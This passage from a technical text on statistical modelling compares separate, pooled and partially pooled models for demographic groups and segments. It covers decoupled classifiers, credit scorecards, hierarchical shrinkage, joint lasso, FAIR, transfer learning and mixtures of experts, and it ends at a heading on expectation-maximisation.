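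On a number of datasets, fully separate regressions did clearly worse than the single regression with the attribute as an input, even though every group had at least 100 cases. Ustun and colleagues add that some groups may still be worse off when their models also use data from other groups. Because the groups were mostly arbitrary and the models all linear, the experiments provide little evidence of how often separate models help real demographic groups, or whether they help learning methods that can model interactions themselves.

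Dwork and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recognise suits in photographs, using features from a neural network. The data had 462 pictures of men in suits and only 44 of women in suits. The pooled and decoupled classifiers were both 94.5% accurate, and their lists of the ten women most likely to be wearing a suit had eight women in common. Of the other two women on the pooled classifier's list, one wore a tuxedo and one a blazer, styles more typical of the men. Dwork and colleagues present this as an anecdote, but it shows how two equally accurate models can rank the members of a small group differently.

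### Splitting only where it helps

When the data includes several group attributes, the model builder also has to decide how finely to divide it. In 2019, Ustun and colleagues proposed a method that divides the data step by step. It aims to meet the two conditions from the previous section, that no group should do worse with its own model than with the pooled model or another group's model.

1. Fit one pooled model.
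2. For every current group and every attribute not yet used to divide it, fit trial models to the subgroups. Skip divisions that leave a subgroup too small, for example with fewer cases than inputs.
3. Keep the division with the lowest estimated risk of breaking either condition.
4. Repeat until no permitted division remains, saving the set of models after each step.
5. Test every saved set on held-out data, discard those that significantly harm some group, and choose from the rest, for example by the error of the worst-off group.

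The result can be uneven, with one model for young men, one for older men and one for all women.

The risk estimate in step 3 is a sum of terms of the form 4 × exp(−n d²/2), where n is a group's number of training cases and d is the accuracy its model gains over an alternative. With 1,000 cases, the term is 0.03 for a gain of ten percentage points and 1.15 for a gain of five. A value above 1 is useless as an upper limit on a probability, but it can still be used to rank one division against another.

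Ustun and colleagues use integer programming to search for the linear classifier with the fewest training errors. A classifier fitted to one group can't make more training errors on that group than the pooled classifier does, because the pooled classifier is also a candidate in the search. Logistic regression doesn't guarantee this, because it minimises a different loss.

A good result on training data may not carry over to new cases, and the paper derives how much data would ensure that it does. Let |H| be the number of classifiers in the model class, |Z| the number of groups, δ the accepted chance of failure and ε the smallest training gain of a group's model over any alternative. Both conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ if every group has a positive ε and

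n ≥ [64 ln|H| + 4 ln(2|Z|²/δ)] / ε²

With ten coefficients that can each take 11 values, four groups, a 5% chance of failure and a gain of five points, the formula requires about 624,000 cases per group. Its constants are loose, since a standard argument reduces the requirement to 2 ln(2|H||Z|/δ)/ε², or about 23,000, but most groups have fewer cases than that. The largest dataset in the paper has 62,916 cases in four groups.

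In practice, protection against harm therefore comes from the held-out tests in step 5, which are McNemar tests and use only the cases where two classifiers disagree. Each group needs one test for each model in the set, and the p-value threshold falls as the number of tests grows. With 12 groups and nine models there are 108 tests, so an overall significance level of 10% requires a p-value below about 0.0009 in each test. Suppose a group has 100 held-out cases and its own model disagrees with the pooled one on 20 of them. If its own model is wrong on 17 of the 20, the p-value is 0.0013 and the set of models still passes, even though the group's error rate has risen by 14 points. Ustun and colleagues call this approach optimistic and mention the reverse, dividing the data only when there is evidence of a gain, which seems safer for small groups.

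The table compares the method with one logistic regression per group on test data. The largest gain is the improvement in accuracy over the pooled model for the group that improved most. A violation is a comparison in which a group did significantly worse with its own model than with the pooled model or another group's model.

| Outcome | Groups | Largest gain, one model per group (points) | Violations | Models in the adaptive set | Largest gain, adaptive set (points) | Violations |
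|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 17.6 | 1 | 9 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Sleep apnea | 6 | 13.7 | 0 | 2 | 30.8 | 0 |
| Rearrest | 6 | 11.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 6 | 13.6 | 0 | 6 | 14.4 | 0 |

The adaptive sets had no violations, but the same procedure with logistic regression had at least one violation on four of the five datasets. The gains in the table are for the group that gained the most in each dataset. Ustun and colleagues report that overall test error varied little between methods.

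The data preparation may also have made models for small groups look more accurate than they are. Ustun and colleagues balanced the outcomes within each group, and their income data has 49,440 rows, more than the 48,842 in the public census dataset it comes from. Some rows must therefore be copies, and as in Suriyakumar and colleagues' study, copies of the same person may be in both the training and the test data. That study's results for sleep apnea were more mixed, with separate models helping some groups and harming others.

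### Separate models in credit scoring

Banks have long divided their customers into segments and built a separate scorecard for each one. A scorecard is a model that adds up points for a borrower's characteristics. Banks sometimes segment customers because they have different data for different groups. For example, only a model for people with credit cards can use the share of their credit limit they have drawn. Banks also expect segmentation to improve accuracy, and one 2001 estimate of the typical improvement was 5% to 10%.

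Bijak and Thomas tested this expectation in *Does segmentation always improve model performance in credit scoring?* (2012), and Bijak presented the work again in *Selected Modelling Problems in Credit Scoring* (2013). They compared three ways of segmenting borrowers with a single logistic regression for everybody, without interactions. For the first two, they used CART and CHAID to grow trees that divided borrowers by default rate, then fitted a logistic regression within each segment. The third, LOTUS, chose the segments by how well the regressions inside them would fit. The table gives the Gini coefficient on held-out borrowers, which is 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. At 0.4, a model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one 70% of the time.

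| Data | Borrowers | Single model | CART segments | CHAID segments | LOTUS segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank, 1994 | 7,835 | 0.397 | 0.359 | 0.351 | 0.386 |
| UK bank, 1994–96 | 39,858 | 0.635 | 0.618 | 0.622 | 0.634 |
| European credit bureau, 2008–09 | 186,574 | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.805 | 0.803 |

Segmentation didn't noticeably improve the ranking in any of the three datasets. On the smallest dataset, the segmented models did two to three points better than the single model in training but one to five points worse on new borrowers, as one would expect from extra variance. The standard errors there are about three points, however, so the losses could be chance. On the largest dataset, variance was hardly a problem, and segmentation still gained nothing.

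This may be because the segments differed greatly in their level of risk but apparently not much in how the other characteristics related to it. In the second dataset, CART divided loans by amount and purpose into six segments with default rates from 1.1% to 26.1%. Knowing only a borrower's segment gave a Gini coefficient of 0.57 in the training data, so the division looked very informative. But the single model captured the same information by using amount and purpose as inputs.

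The study also shows that a large group can have too little data for its own model when the outcome is rare, because the number of positive cases limits what a model can learn. One CHAID segment in the credit bureau data had 6,156 borrowers but only 16 defaults, too few for a scorecard, so Bijak gave everyone in it the same 0.3% risk.

Logistic regression without interactions is a weak baseline by current standards, and a more flexible pooled model should be harder to outperform. Pieters (2026), in *Evaluating machine learning models for credit risk prediction across retail segments*, used AutoGluon, software that automatically trains and combines models such as boosted trees and neural networks, on South African credit applications. One general model ranked applicants better than the separate models in all three product segments. This is probably because a flexible general model can learn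 product-specific patterns where they matter and use everyone's data for the rest. The study covers one lender's data, and its segments are types of credit product rather than groups of people. *The benefits of segmentation* compared eight techniques, including linear models fitted within segments and non-linear models, on six datasets from different industries, and no technique was always best.

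Outside credit scoring, separate models have sometimes outperformed flexible pooled ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues' random forests for patients with kidney injury may be an example, although copied patient records could have distorted the result.

### Overlapping groups

People belong to many groups at once, and dividing the data by every combination soon leaves few cases in each. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 groups, so 1,000 cases leave an average of about 31 per group. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear which combinations to consider or how far to subdivide.

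An alternative to Ustun and colleagues' adaptive division is to give each attribute its own adjustment to the shared parameters. An older woman's model is then the shared parameters plus the adjustments for women and for older people. Five attributes need six sets of parameters this way instead of 32. This fails when the effect of a combination differs from the sum of the separate effects, as in the invented dataset where the outcome was positive only for young men and old women.

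Separate models can also make predictions jump when the groups are defined by a numeric cutoff. For example, if one model covers patients under 60 and another covers those 60 and over, a patient's prediction can jump on their sixtieth birthday. A single model that includes an interaction with age as a continuous variable avoids this.

### Unknown or wrong group membership

With separate models, the builder needs to know a new case's group to choose which model to use. If the attribute is missing, the builder can use a pooled model, or average the groups' predictions, weighting each by the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to that group. If the probabilities and group models are accurate, this average equals the best prediction that ignores the attribute. If the training data don't record the groups either, a model has to learn them. The method in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness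 Without Harm* learns them together with the decoupled classifiers.

A wrong group label can increase error more than a missing one. In the earlier example with 900 cases of slope +1 and 100 of slope −1, using the wrong group's model gives an excess error of 4. The pooled model's excess error in the large group is 0.04, so pooling is better for that group on average if more than 1% of its members get the wrong label at prediction time. In the small group, the pooled model's excess error is 3.24, so pooling is better only if more than 81% of the labels are wrong. Separate models therefore suit attributes that are recorded reliably, such as the hospital, better than attributes that people report inconsistently.

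### Upkeep

A team that fits separate models for ten hospitals has to document, refit and monitor all ten. Software can refit them with little extra work, but it is harder to notice when one has gone wrong, because each check relies on one hospital's recent cases. A pooled model also needs checking hospital by hospital, so part of this burden isn't specific to separate models. A new hospital has no model of its own until it has collected enough data, and the pooled model is the natural substitute in the meantime.

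The models' outputs also have to stay comparable. If a lender ranks all applicants on one list, equal scores from different groups' models must represent the same risk. Bijak put all the scorecards on a common scale for this reason. When one model's calibration drifts, its group moves up or down the list relative to other groups, even if the model still ranks the group's own members correctly.

### Legal limits

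Laws in some places forbid group-specific rules for certain decisions. Dwork and colleagues note that weighting an applicant's characteristics differently according to a protected attribute can be illegal, for example in hiring. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A separate hiring model for each sex would be hard to reconcile with that rule, even if it predicted better for both.

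The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other attributes. Age is a partial exception. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, allows separate scorecards by age as long as the system doesn't count an older applicant's age against them. The regulation also generally stops lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages, so many lenders lack the data to test whether the relationship differs between those groups. In insurance, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that from December 2012 insurers could no longer charge women and men different premiums, so an insurer in the EU can't use sex to set an individual's price even if women's and men's claims follow different relationships.

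Medicine has usually been more permissive. PREVENT, for example, has separate equations for women and men. Ustun and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose of the decision. They consider equal treatment or equal impact an appropriate aim in hiring or sentencing. In medicine, where everyone wants an accurate diagnosis, they argue for using the most accurate model for each group, as long as no group does worse as a result.

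If the law prohibits using the group attribute, a model builder can look for a permitted measurement that explains the difference between the groups, or use a more flexible pooled model. Either approach may still be unlawful, because the measurement can act as a proxy for the protected attribute, and a flexible model can reconstruct that attribute from the other inputs.

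## Sharing information between group models

With 100 cases in the small group of the earlier example, neither source of data gives a good slope on its own. The small group's own cases give an expected excess error of 0.040. The large group's slope, applied to the small group, does slightly worse at 0.044. Of that, 0.040 comes from the true difference of 0.2 between the slopes and 0.004 from noise. But the errors of the two estimates are unrelated, so an average of the two can be more accurate than either. With weight w on the small group's own slope,

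expected error = w² × 0.040 + (1 − w)² × 0.044

This is smallest at w = 0.53, where it equals 0.021. The ordinary pooled fit gives the small group's own slope a weight of only 0.1, and its error is 0.036.

Partial pooling covers methods that place each group's model between a fit to its own data and a pattern shared across groups. The best weight here depends on the true difference of 0.2, which nobody knows in practice. Most of the methods below estimate this difference or work around not knowing it.

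### The hierarchical model

A hierarchical model treats the groups' coefficients as draws from a common distribution. For a single slope,

β_g = β_0 + δ_g, where δ_g has mean 0 and variance τ²

Like the model in the first section, this one splits each group's slope into a shared part and a departure from it, but it adds an assumption about how large departures tend to be. It requires exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, the builder has no reason to expect one group to depart further than another, or in a particular direction. The slopes don't need to have literally been drawn at random.

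Let b_g be the slope estimated from group g's own n_g cases. If the input has variance 1 and the noise has variance σ², the sampling variance of b_g is s² = σ²/n_g. Now estimate the group's slope by w b_g + (1 − w)β_0. The error of this estimate is w times the sampling error of b_g, minus (1 − w) times the departure δ_g. The two are independent, so

expected error = w² s² + (1 − w)² τ²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w s² = (1 − w)τ², and therefore

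w = τ² / (τ² + s²) = n_g / (n_g + σ²/τ²)

The resulting error is τ² s² / (τ² + s²), which is always below both τ² and s². According to the second form of the weight, the shared slope counts for as much as σ²/τ² extra cases. With σ² = 4 and a typical departure of τ = 0.2, that is 100 cases:

| Cases in the group | Weight on its own slope | Error, own slope | Error, shared slope | Error, weighted average |
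|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 |

(The table treats β_0 as known exactly, which is why the third row shows 0.020 and not 0.021.)

Averaging the pooled and separate estimates helps most when the two methods would perform about equally well. When one method is much better, it is already nearly as good as the average. The weight also changes smoothly as data arrives, so a new hospital can start with the shared slope and move towards its own without anyone deciding when to switch models.

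The penalty in the first section gives the same estimate. If the error is a sum over cases, minimising the error plus λδ_g² gives the weight n_g/(n_g + λ), so λ corresponds to σ²/τ². With several coefficients, w becomes a matrix. If groups with a steep slope for one input also tend to have a steep slope for another, the matrix adjusts the estimate of the second slope using evidence about the first.

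### Estimating how much groups differ

With many groups, the data themselves reveal τ. The groups' own estimates scatter more than their true slopes do, because sampling error adds to the real differences:

variance of the b_g across groups = τ² + average s²

Suppose 50 hospitals have 100 patients each, and their separately fitted slopes have a variance of 0.08. If sampling error accounts for 0.04 of that, the estimate of τ² is the remaining 0.04. Using such an estimate in the formula for the weight is called empirical Bayes.

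*Forecasting with panel data* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2026) uses a version that leaves out the subtraction and treats all the scatter as real differences between groups. The estimate of τ² then can't be negative, but the group estimates are shrunk too little. In the hospital example, the weight would be 0.67 instead of 0.5, and the expected error would rise only slightly, from 0.020 to 0.022.

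With only two groups, there is just one difference to learn from. In the earlier example of the small group with 100 cases, suppose the builder knows the shared slope exactly. To estimate the weight, the builder squares the gap between that slope and the group's own estimate, subtracts 0.04 for sampling error, and uses zero if the result is negative. The expected error is then about 0.035, hardly better than the 0.040 of separate fitting, because having to estimate the weight removes most of the gain calculated from the formula. Choosing the amount of shrinkage by its error on held-out cases has the same problem, because it relies on the same few cases.

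A Bayesian analysis instead starts from a prior, a distribution describing which values of τ are plausible before seeing the data. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, use this approach in medical trials to study whether a drug's effect differs between subgroups of patients. They note that a grouping variable usually has only two to five levels, too few to estimate τ well. For such cases they use a half-normal prior with scale φ, which implies a median departure of 0.37φ, with 90% of departures between 0.01φ and 2.18φ. They suggest setting φ by default to the effect the trial was designed to detect.

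The choice of prior can matter a great deal. In the GALLIUM trial of a lymphoma treatment, the overall hazard ratio was 0.66, so the new treatment reduced the risk of progression or death at any given moment by about a third. In the subgroup with a low-risk prognosis, which had only 40 such events, the raw hazard ratio was 1.17 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.19), which suggests harm. Six shrinkage models with different priors gave estimates from 0.68 to 0.89 for this subgroup. All six suggest a benefit, but a doctor might act differently on the highest and the lowest.

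### The joint lasso

Many prediction problems have more inputs than cases, and then a group's own regression may not even have a unique solution. The usual remedy is the lasso, which adds a charge on the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. Dondelinger and Mukherjee (2016), in *High-dimensional regression over disease subgroups*, extended it to groups by also charging for differences between them. Their method, later named the joint lasso, minimises

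Σ_g [ squared error on group g + λ × Σ_j |β_gj| ] + γ × Σ_pairs Σ_j (β_gj − β_hj)²

where β_gj is the coefficient of input j in group g and the last sum runs over every pair of groups g and h. Raising γ moves the result from separate models towards a pooled one, as the charge on departures did in the first section. The builder chooses λ and γ by testing on held-out cases. A variant charges for the absolute difference instead of its square, which can make two groups' coefficients exactly equal.

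No group serves as the centre here, so every group pulls on every other. For one input and two groups, and ignoring the λ term, the solution satisfies

n_S × (shift of the small group's slope) = n_L × (shift of the large group's slope) = γ × (remaining gap)

With 100 cases in the small group and 900 in the large group, the small group's slope therefore moves nine times as far as the large group's. If the separate estimates are 0.8 and 1.0 and γ is 100, the slopes become 0.895 and 0.989.

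Dondelinger and Mukherjee simulated nine groups with 200 inputs and 250 cases in total, and varied how many of the groups had identical coefficients. The joint lasso predicted better than both a pooled lasso and separate ones when some but not all of the groups had identical coefficients. It also predicted well when all nine groups were identical or all were different. With four identical groups, the separate models improved steadily as data were added, while the pooled model remained worse.

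The results on real data were less uniform. Among 767 people ranging from cognitively normal to diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, the joint lasso predicted two-year cognitive decline better than a pooled lasso, especially in the diagnosed group. Separate models did so badly that the paper's plot omits them. For patients with the nerve disease ALS, the improvement was modest. On about 500 cancer cell lines grouped by tissue, the joint lasso matched or improved on the pooled model for most of 24 drugs. The paper breaks down the results by tissue for two drugs, and the pooled model was best for one of them.

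The builder can also push the models for some pairs of groups to be more similar than others. Dondelinger and Mukherjee tried basing the strength of this push on how similar the groups' inputs were, but it made little difference. Groups with similar inputs don't necessarily have similar relationships between inputs and outcomes.

### FAIR

Smolyak and colleagues wanted a method that favours small groups and still produces an ordinary regression that clinicians can read. Their method, FAIR (Functionally Adaptive Interaction Regularization), picks a large group as the base, with coefficients β_1, and gives every other group a set of departures δ_g. It minimises

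(1/n_1) × squared error on group 1 using β_1 + Σ_g≥2 (1/n_g) × squared error on group g using β_1 + δ_g + λ_1 |β_1| + Σ_g≥2 λ_g |δ_g|

where |·| is the sum of absolute values. The method has two main ingredients. Dividing by n_g makes each group count equally however few cases it has, and each group has its own λ_g. One group's departures can therefore stay free while another's shrink to zero.

The researchers tested FAIR on the simulation described earlier, with 300 cases in the large group and 100 in the small one. Over 250 repetitions, FAIR had the lowest squared error for the small group. The joint lasso's error was slightly higher, often within the margin of error, and both methods predicted better for that group than separate models or a single model with a group indicator. As the researchers increased the number of coefficients that differed between the groups, the advantage over separate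 models disappeared, because the large group's data became less useful for predicting the small group. FAIR ran about 19 times faster than the joint lasso because standard lasso software can fit it.

In a second test, the models predicted how long diabetic patients would stay in hospital. The training data had 2,000 patients admitted for respiratory problems and 200 for injuries. FAIR predicted best for the injury patients but not for the respiratory patients. Most of the injury group's departures were exactly zero. One exception was arrival by transfer, which lengthened the predicted stay for injury patients only, perhaps because hospitals transfer the more serious injuries.

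The weaker result for the large group probably follows from the design. Dividing by n_g gives 200 injury patients as much influence on the shared coefficients as 2,000 respiratory patients, so noise from the small group affects predictions for the large one. Smolyak and colleagues also tuned every method for the small group's accuracy. They suggest giving the large group its own model, which avoids the problem but requires a second model. They also say that FAIR is unnecessary when groups are very similar or very different, and that someone who only wants the highest accuracy should consider more advanced machine learning. They compared FAIR only with other linear models.

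### Forecasts for cities and prices

Economists face the same choice when they forecast many related series, such as house prices in hundreds of cities. Each city is a group, and its past quarters are the cases. Pesaran and colleagues compared eight methods on two datasets. The first has quarterly house-price changes in 362 US metropolitan areas. They predicted each area's change from its last change and recent changes in nearby areas, the region and the country. The second has monthly inflation for 187 categories of consumer prices. Each forecast used the latest 60 periods.

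Two of the methods share information in the way described above. Empirical Bayes shrinks each series' coefficients towards the average over all series. The other method leaves the coefficients alone and averages the separate and pooled forecasts, with one weight for all series. In the simplest case, the best weight on the separate forecast is

(error from ignoring differences) / (error from ignoring differences + error from estimating each series alone)

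which has the same form as the shrinkage weight.

| Data and method | Average squared error relative to separate models | Series predicted better than by separate models | Series for which the method was worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, separate | 1.00 | – | 57% |
| House prices, pooled | 0.92 | 61% | 16% |
| House prices, averaged forecasts | 0.92 | 94% | 0% |
| House prices, empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 94% | 0.3% |
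| Inflation, separate | 1.00 | – | 44% |
| Inflation, pooled | 0.88 | 44% | 40% |
| Inflation, averaged forecasts | 0.93 | 73% | 0% |
| Inflation, empirical Bayes | 0.89 | 98% | 0% |

For inflation, the pooled model had a slightly lower average error than empirical Bayes, but it predicted most categories less accurately than their separate models did. A few volatile prices with very large errors presumably dominate the average. In tests on individual categories, the pooled forecasts were significantly better than the separate ones for 35 categories and significantly worse for 60, while the empirical Bayes forecasts were significantly better for 134 and significantly worse for none. Someone forecasting a single category therefore has good reason to prefer empirical Bayes.

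Separate models did much better when the inputs were close to their usual values. For house prices in such quarters, the pooled model's error was 16% higher than that of separate models, while the error with empirical Bayes was still about 4% lower than that of separate models. A noisy slope adds little error near the middle of the data, but a pooled model can still get a city's usual level wrong there.

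In simulations by the same researchers, pooling reduced the error by about 25% when each series had 20 periods, the slopes did not differ and the inputs were away from their mean. It raised the error by more than half when each series had 100 periods and the slopes differed greatly. Empirical Bayes did no worse on average than separate models in any setting, although with 100 periods the two performed almost the same.

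### Transfer learning

Transfer learning fits a model to the large group first and then adapts it to the small one. The most common version is fine-tuning, which continues training on the small group's data with small steps. The parameters start at the large group's values and move only part of the way towards those that the small group's data alone would give.

For a single slope, this is equivalent to shrinkage. Suppose each step closes 10% of the remaining gap between the current slope and the small group's own estimate. After seven steps, the slope has moved 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% of the way, almost exactly the best weight in the example at the start of this section. More steps reduce the bias from the large group but add noise from the small group's data. Neural networks have no such simple formula, but the number and size of the steps have a similar effect.

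Gao and Cui tested the idea in *Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities* (2020), using data from US cancer patients of European and African ancestry. The models used gene or protein activity to predict whether a patient would survive, or avoid progression, beyond a given time. They kept 224 versions of the task, with different cancers, outcomes and time limits, on which a pooled neural network worked reasonably well. Patients of African ancestry typically made up 12% of the patients in each version. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For patients of European ancestry, AUROC averaged 0.73 with pooled networks and 0.71 with separate ones. For patients of African ancestry, it averaged 0.67 with pooled networks, 0.58 with separate ones and 0.69 with transfer.

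The gain over separate networks is large, but the 0.02 gain over pooled networks is less certain because Gao and Cui tried three transfer methods on each task and reported whichever scored best. If the three methods were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.024, picking the highest score would by itself add 0.02 on average.

Their evidence that the relationships differed is also weaker than it looks. Logistic regressions fitted separately to the two groups had coefficients with a median correlation of only 0.04, but one of the tasks had 200 inputs and 43 patients of African ancestry. With so few patients, the coefficients would be mostly noise, and their correlation would be close to zero even if the true relationships were identical. Their simulations are more convincing. As in Kumar and Cui's larger 2026 simulation, pooled networks were less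 accurate for a group only when it was smaller and also followed a different relationship.

A follow-up, *Optimizing clinico-genomic disease prediction across ancestries* (Gao and Cui, 2024), used larger datasets to predict who has a disease from genetic variants and a few personal characteristics. In each dataset the larger group had European ancestry. The table gives the AUROC for the smaller group.

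| Disease and smaller group | Network, pooled | Network, separate | Network, transfer | Logistic, pooled | Logistic, separate | Logistic, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, East Asian | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Prostate cancer, African American | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Alzheimer's disease, Latin American | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
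| Alzheimer's disease, African American | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

This time the researchers used a single method for each type of model, and transfer improved the networks in all four datasets. For prostate cancer, the network for African American men scored 0.74 with transfer, close to the 0.75 that men of European ancestry had with their own network. Transfer also can't harm the larger group, because that group keeps the model fitted before adaptation.

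Transfer between logistic regressions mostly failed, and for three of the four groups it did slightly worse than pooling. Gao and Cui argue that linear models can't learn and transfer complex patterns, but that can't be the whole explanation, because transfer also failed on synthetic data whose outcomes they had generated from a weighted sum of the inputs, noise and a cutoff. A logistic regression has nearly the right form for such data, and the formulas above show that a linear model can gain from partial pooling. Their method of adapting the regressions may have adjusted them by the wrong amount.

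### When borrowing harms

Negative transfer occurs when using other groups' data makes a model's predictions for a group worse. In the prostate cancer results, for example, the pooled network had an AUROC of 0.60 for African American men, while a network trained on their data alone, with less than a tenth as many cases, reached 0.67.

Partial pooling can harm a group too, and the hierarchical model shows when. For a group whose true departure is δ, the weighted average has an expected error of w² s² + (1 − w)² δ². The group's own estimate has an error of s². Putting in the formula for w and simplifying, the weighted average is worse whenever

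δ² > 2τ² + s²

With τ = 0.2 and 100 cases, so that s is also 0.2, this means a departure of more than 0.35. If departures follow a bell curve, about 8% of groups depart by that much. Shrinkage halves the average error over all groups, but it raises the error for a group with a departure of 0.6 from 0.04 to 0.10.

Wolbers and colleagues examined this situation in simulated trials with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. They estimated treatment effects rather than predicting outcomes, but the shrinkage works the same way. In one scenario, the drug worked in every subgroup except one, which contained 30% of the patients and had a true hazard ratio of 1. The errors below are root mean squared errors of the log hazard ratio, and the ranges cover three priors.

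| Estimate | Average error, all subgroups | Error where the drug fails | Bias there | How often the 95% interval contains the truth there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup's own data | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 95% |
| Whole trial | 0.15 | 0.41 | −0.39 | 15% |
| Shrinkage, one grouping variable at a time | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.28 | −0.09 to −0.22 | 82% to 93% |
| Shrinkage, all grouping variables together | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.28 to 0.31 | −0.19 to −0.24 | 73% to 81% |

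Across all scenarios, shrinkage reduced the overall error by 8% to 43%. But where the drug did not work, the strongest shrinkage produced a typical hazard ratio of about 0.79, as if the drug cut the risk by a fifth.

The rule above explains this quite well. Most subgroups had effects close to the overall one, so their departures from it have a variance of only about 0.011. With s = 0.20, shrinkage should do harm when a subgroup's departure exceeds about 0.25, and the failing subgroup's was 0.39. For that subgroup, the formula predicts an error of 0.31, which is at the top of the range that Wolbers and colleagues found for models with all grouping variables together. The model shrank this subgroup's estimate so strongly toward the overall effect because the other subgroups were so similar.

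Shrinkage was nevertheless better at finding the subgroup in which the drug failed. It gave that subgroup the least favourable estimate in 63% to 67% of trials, compared with 51% for estimates based only on each subgroup's own data. Without shrinkage, a small subgroup with a few unlucky patients often looks worst. A shrunken estimate can therefore help decide which group to investigate, even if it is a poor guide to how to treat that group.

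One response is to use a prior under which most departures are tiny and a few are large. The horseshoe prior, for example, pulls small estimates almost to zero but leaves large ones nearly unchanged. Wolbers and colleagues used it in models that included all grouping variables together, and it helped only a little. The models identified the failing subgroup in 65% of trials, compared with 62% with a bell-curve prior, and the bias in the table remained. A prior can leave a departure nearly unchanged only if the departure stands out clearly from the noise.

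Outside knowledge can also justify not shrinking a group towards the others. If a drug acts on a particular protein, patients who lack the protein would be expected to respond differently, and Wolbers and colleagues suggest not shrinking such a group's difference from the others. Similarly, a children's hospital isn't exchangeable with the general hospitals in a dataset, and shrinking its model towards their average would import a pattern learned almost entirely from adults. The model builder could fit it separately or let it borrow information only from other children's hospitals.

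## Mixtures of experts and groups that are not labelled

Separate models and partial pooling need a column that records each case's group. Without one, the builder has to estimate which cases belong together and, at the same time, how the outcome depends on the inputs in each group. A mixture of experts does this with several models, called experts, and a gating network that calculates from the input how much each expert contributes.

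### Experts and a gating network

The design comes from Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They wanted to reduce interference, which occurs when a single network learns several subtasks and an adjustment that helps with one makes it worse at another. In their design, expert i predicts o_i(x), and the gating network gives each expert a score s_i(x). A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

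p_i(x) = exp(s_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x))

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Raising one expert's score by 1 multiplies the ratio of its weight to any other expert's weight by about 2.7.

In the earlier Simpson's paradox table, group A followed x + 5 at low values of x and group B followed x − 3 at high ones. A mixture of experts can use those two lines as its experts, with gating scores of 0 for A's line and 5(x − 4) for B's. At x = 3, A's line gets a weight of 99.3%, and the weighted prediction is 7.95. The true value is 8, and the single pooled line predicted 5.7. Increasing the 5 makes the switch at x = 4 sharper, and setting it to zero gives both lines a weight of one half everywhere.

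### Three ways to measure the error

With the same experts and gate, training can produce very different solutions depending on the error it minimises. The obvious choice is the squared error of the blended prediction:

blend error = (y − Σ_i p_i o_i)²

Jacobs and colleagues objected that this couples the experts, because each one learns to correct whatever error the others leave. They considered two alternatives. One treats the gate as choosing a single expert at random, with probabilities p_i, and takes the average squared error:

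choice error = Σ_i p_i (y − o_i)²

The other treats each expert's prediction as the centre of a bell curve and measures how improbable the outcome was under the weighted curves:

mixture error = −log Σ_i p_i exp(−(y − o_i)²/2)

Suppose the true outcome is 10, one expert predicts 9, the other predicts 13, and the gate gives them equal weights. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, changes each prediction in the direction that reduces the error. The table shows the direction and relative size of the change.

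| Error function | Error | Change to the prediction of 9 | Change to the prediction of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 1.0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Choice | 5.0 | +1.00 | −3.00 |
| Mixture | 1.2 | +0.98 | −0.05 |

Minimising the blend error moves the better expert away from the truth, because the blend of 11 is too high and lowering either expert's prediction reduces it. The experts cooperate in the sense that predictions of 8 and 12 would give a blend error of zero, although neither is right.

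The choice error removes this incentive. It equals the blend error plus the weighted spread of the experts' predictions around the blend, which is 1 + 4 in this example. Experts that share a case therefore can't reduce it to zero unless they make the same prediction, so training tends to give each case to one expert. But training on the choice error changes the worse expert most, which early in training pushes every expert to fit every case.

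The mixture error instead mostly changes the expert that already fits best. Its changes are proportional to h_i × (y − o_i), where

h_i = p_i exp(−(y − o_i)²/2) / Σ_j p_j exp(−(y − o_j)²/2)

h_i is the probability, given the outcome, that expert i produced the case. Here it is 98% for the expert that predicted 9 and 2% for the other. Jacobs and colleagues found that the choice error worked in practice but the mixture error performed better.

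### One training step

A training step under the mixture error has four parts. Continue with the same case and a step size of 0.1, and suppose for simplicity that training can adjust the predictions and gating scores directly:

1. The experts predict 9 and 13, and the gate assigns weights of 0.5 and 0.5.
2. The outcome of 10 gives h values of 0.98 and 0.02.
3. Each prediction moves by 0.1 × h_i × (y − o_i), to 9.098 and 12.995.
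4. Each gating score moves by 0.1 × (h_i − p_i), which raises the better expert's score by 0.048 and lowers the other's by as much. The better expert's weight becomes 0.524.

In a real network, the step changes the parameters that produce these numbers, so it also affects cases with similar inputs. The better expert will get a slightly larger weight on those cases and fit them slightly better, which raises its h on them at the next step. Over many steps, small accidental differences between the experts grow, and the experts come to specialise in different cases.

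### The expectation-maximisation version

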